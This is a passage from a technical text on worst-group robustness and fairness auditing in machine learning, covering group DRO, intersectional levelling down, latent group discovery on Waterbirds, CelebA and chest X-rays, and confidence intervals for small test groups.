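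Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related limit for group DRO. Minimising the worst loss over the known groups gives no direct control over the loss on an unannotated group, which may be higher than under ERM. The tests by Jo and colleagues included such a group, blond men with glasses, on whom group DRO lost almost 30 points.

### Intersections and levelling down

Even when race and sex are both recorded, a problem at their intersection can go unnoticed. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied this using US census survey data and four prediction tasks, such as whether a person is employed. The models were logistic regressions, so the results concern the corrections and not memorisation. One correction set thresholds for each group to meet equalised odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups.

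When these thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap by at least a point, some measure for the combined groups got worse in 94.2% of cases. But the same pattern appeared in 55.0% of cases between two ERM runs that differed only in their random seed. Only 1.7% of the threshold models stayed within a point of ERM's accuracy. Among those, the rate was 61.7%, with a confidence interval that includes 55.0%.

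| Loss compared with ERM, in points | Whole population | Worst group by race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 5.7 | 3.2 |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. It is the fairer measure here because the threshold method maximises it, while ERM optimises for plain accuracy. The worst group's accuracy fell on both measures, but by no more than the population's. Tomar calls this levelling down. Suppose a model detects 90% of positives in one group and 70% in another, at the same false-positive rate. If the second group's scores allow no higher detection rate, the two rates can only be equalised by detecting fewer positives in the first group.

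This concern applies more to the goal of a threshold correction than to thresholds themselves. A developer who chooses thresholds to maximise worst-group accuracy, as in the Waterbirds examples, has no reason to accept a change that lowers it.

Missing group labels changed the audit's recommended method less often than a new random seed did. When Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from the corrections, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. Rerunning the whole audit with a new seed and every label present changed it in 53.8%. But the evaluation always used the full labels, and an audit that lacks them at that stage cannot measure the gap.

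### Searching for groups that nobody labelled

Clustering can suggest groups when no attribute is available. Bissoto and colleagues trained a network to detect an enlarged heart in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then clustered the test images by the network's predictions and by features from a general vision-language model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded data such as age, race and type of view.

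The wider range is partly a result of the clustering method, which used the network's own predictions and so could group confident positive predictions together regardless of the type of patient. In the worst cluster, the network classified nearly every heart as enlarged, and 61% of them were, so its accuracy was 61%. Other clusters look more like real subgroups. One, with 76% accuracy, contained many patients with pacemakers, and another, with 77%, contained many women with tubes or other support devices. Two clusters with nearly the same recorded characteristics differed in accuracy by 6 percentage points, so the records did not capture everything that affected accuracy.

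Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use mistakes to split each class in two and build the split into the classifier. After a first round of training, examples that the network gets right go to an "easy" branch of their class and the others to a "hard" branch. The network then learns to predict the branch, and the class of the winning branch is its answer. If the network follows the misleading attribute in all but a fraction ε of cases, and the attribute matches the label in a fraction ρ, the minority's share of the mistakes is

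(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ].

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 this is 72%, up from 5% of all examples. The formula also shows that the method is weak for overparameterised networks, because the first round has to end before the network fits its training data, or there are no mistakes to sort by.

The hard branches caught 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. A branch can catch most of a minority group and still contain mostly other examples. The easy branch kept 74% of blond women, so at training proportions about 1,000 blond men would share their hard branch with up to 5,900 blond women. The same problem limits AFR.

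With discovered groups, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM and 92.1% and 86.9% for DFR. The method used no group labels, even for choosing settings. On coloured digits it scored 72.9%, below the 76.4% of an older clustering method. Discovered groups are therefore a reasonable substitute when there are no group labels, and inspecting them may show which attribute is worth labelling.

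### How few examples blur the result

Rare groups are rare in test sets too, and this limits what anyone can conclude about them. If a classifier gets a share p of n test examples right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 144 of CelebA's 180 blond men, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 180) = 0.030, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 5.8 points, or 74.2% to 85.8%. The next table gives the same calculation for other groups, also at a measured accuracy of 80%.

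| Test group | Examples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group that Tomar's audit keeps | 25 | 64.3% to 95.7% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 180 | 74.2% to 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 76.9% to 83.1% |
| Entailments with a negation word (MultiNLI) | 886 | 77.4% to 82.6% |
| Men who are not blond (CelebA) | 7,535 | 79.1% to 80.9% |

Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way takes about 680 examples. The formula becomes unreliable for very small groups, and the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards 50%, is a better choice for them. If the classifier gets 20 of 25 examples right, the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 91%.

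The variation that papers report with their results is usually between training runs. AFR's 82.0% on CelebA has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs, but all three classifiers were tested on the same 180 men, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much accuracy would vary with a different 180.

Comparing two methods on the same photographs can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The 6.3-point gap between AFR and DFR is about 11 men. If DFR correctly classified 11 men whom AFR got wrong, and AFR got none right that DFR missed, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If instead only DFR was right on 26 men and only AFR was right on 15, the difference would be 11/√41 = 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96. Papers rarely report these counts.

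Taking the minimum over groups biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If each of 16 groups had 180 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 75%, and an audit would report a worst group where none exists. Using finer groups therefore makes the evaluation less reliable, although it did no harm in training. Tomar found that the worst group differed in 58.4% of comparisons between ERM runs with different seeds.

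The same noise affects the choice of settings. Half of CelebA's validation set, if used for tuning, contains about 90 blond men, so a measured accuracy of 80% on them is uncertain by 8 points either way. This makes it almost impossible to tell which of two penalty values is better when their true accuracies on this group differ by 2 points.
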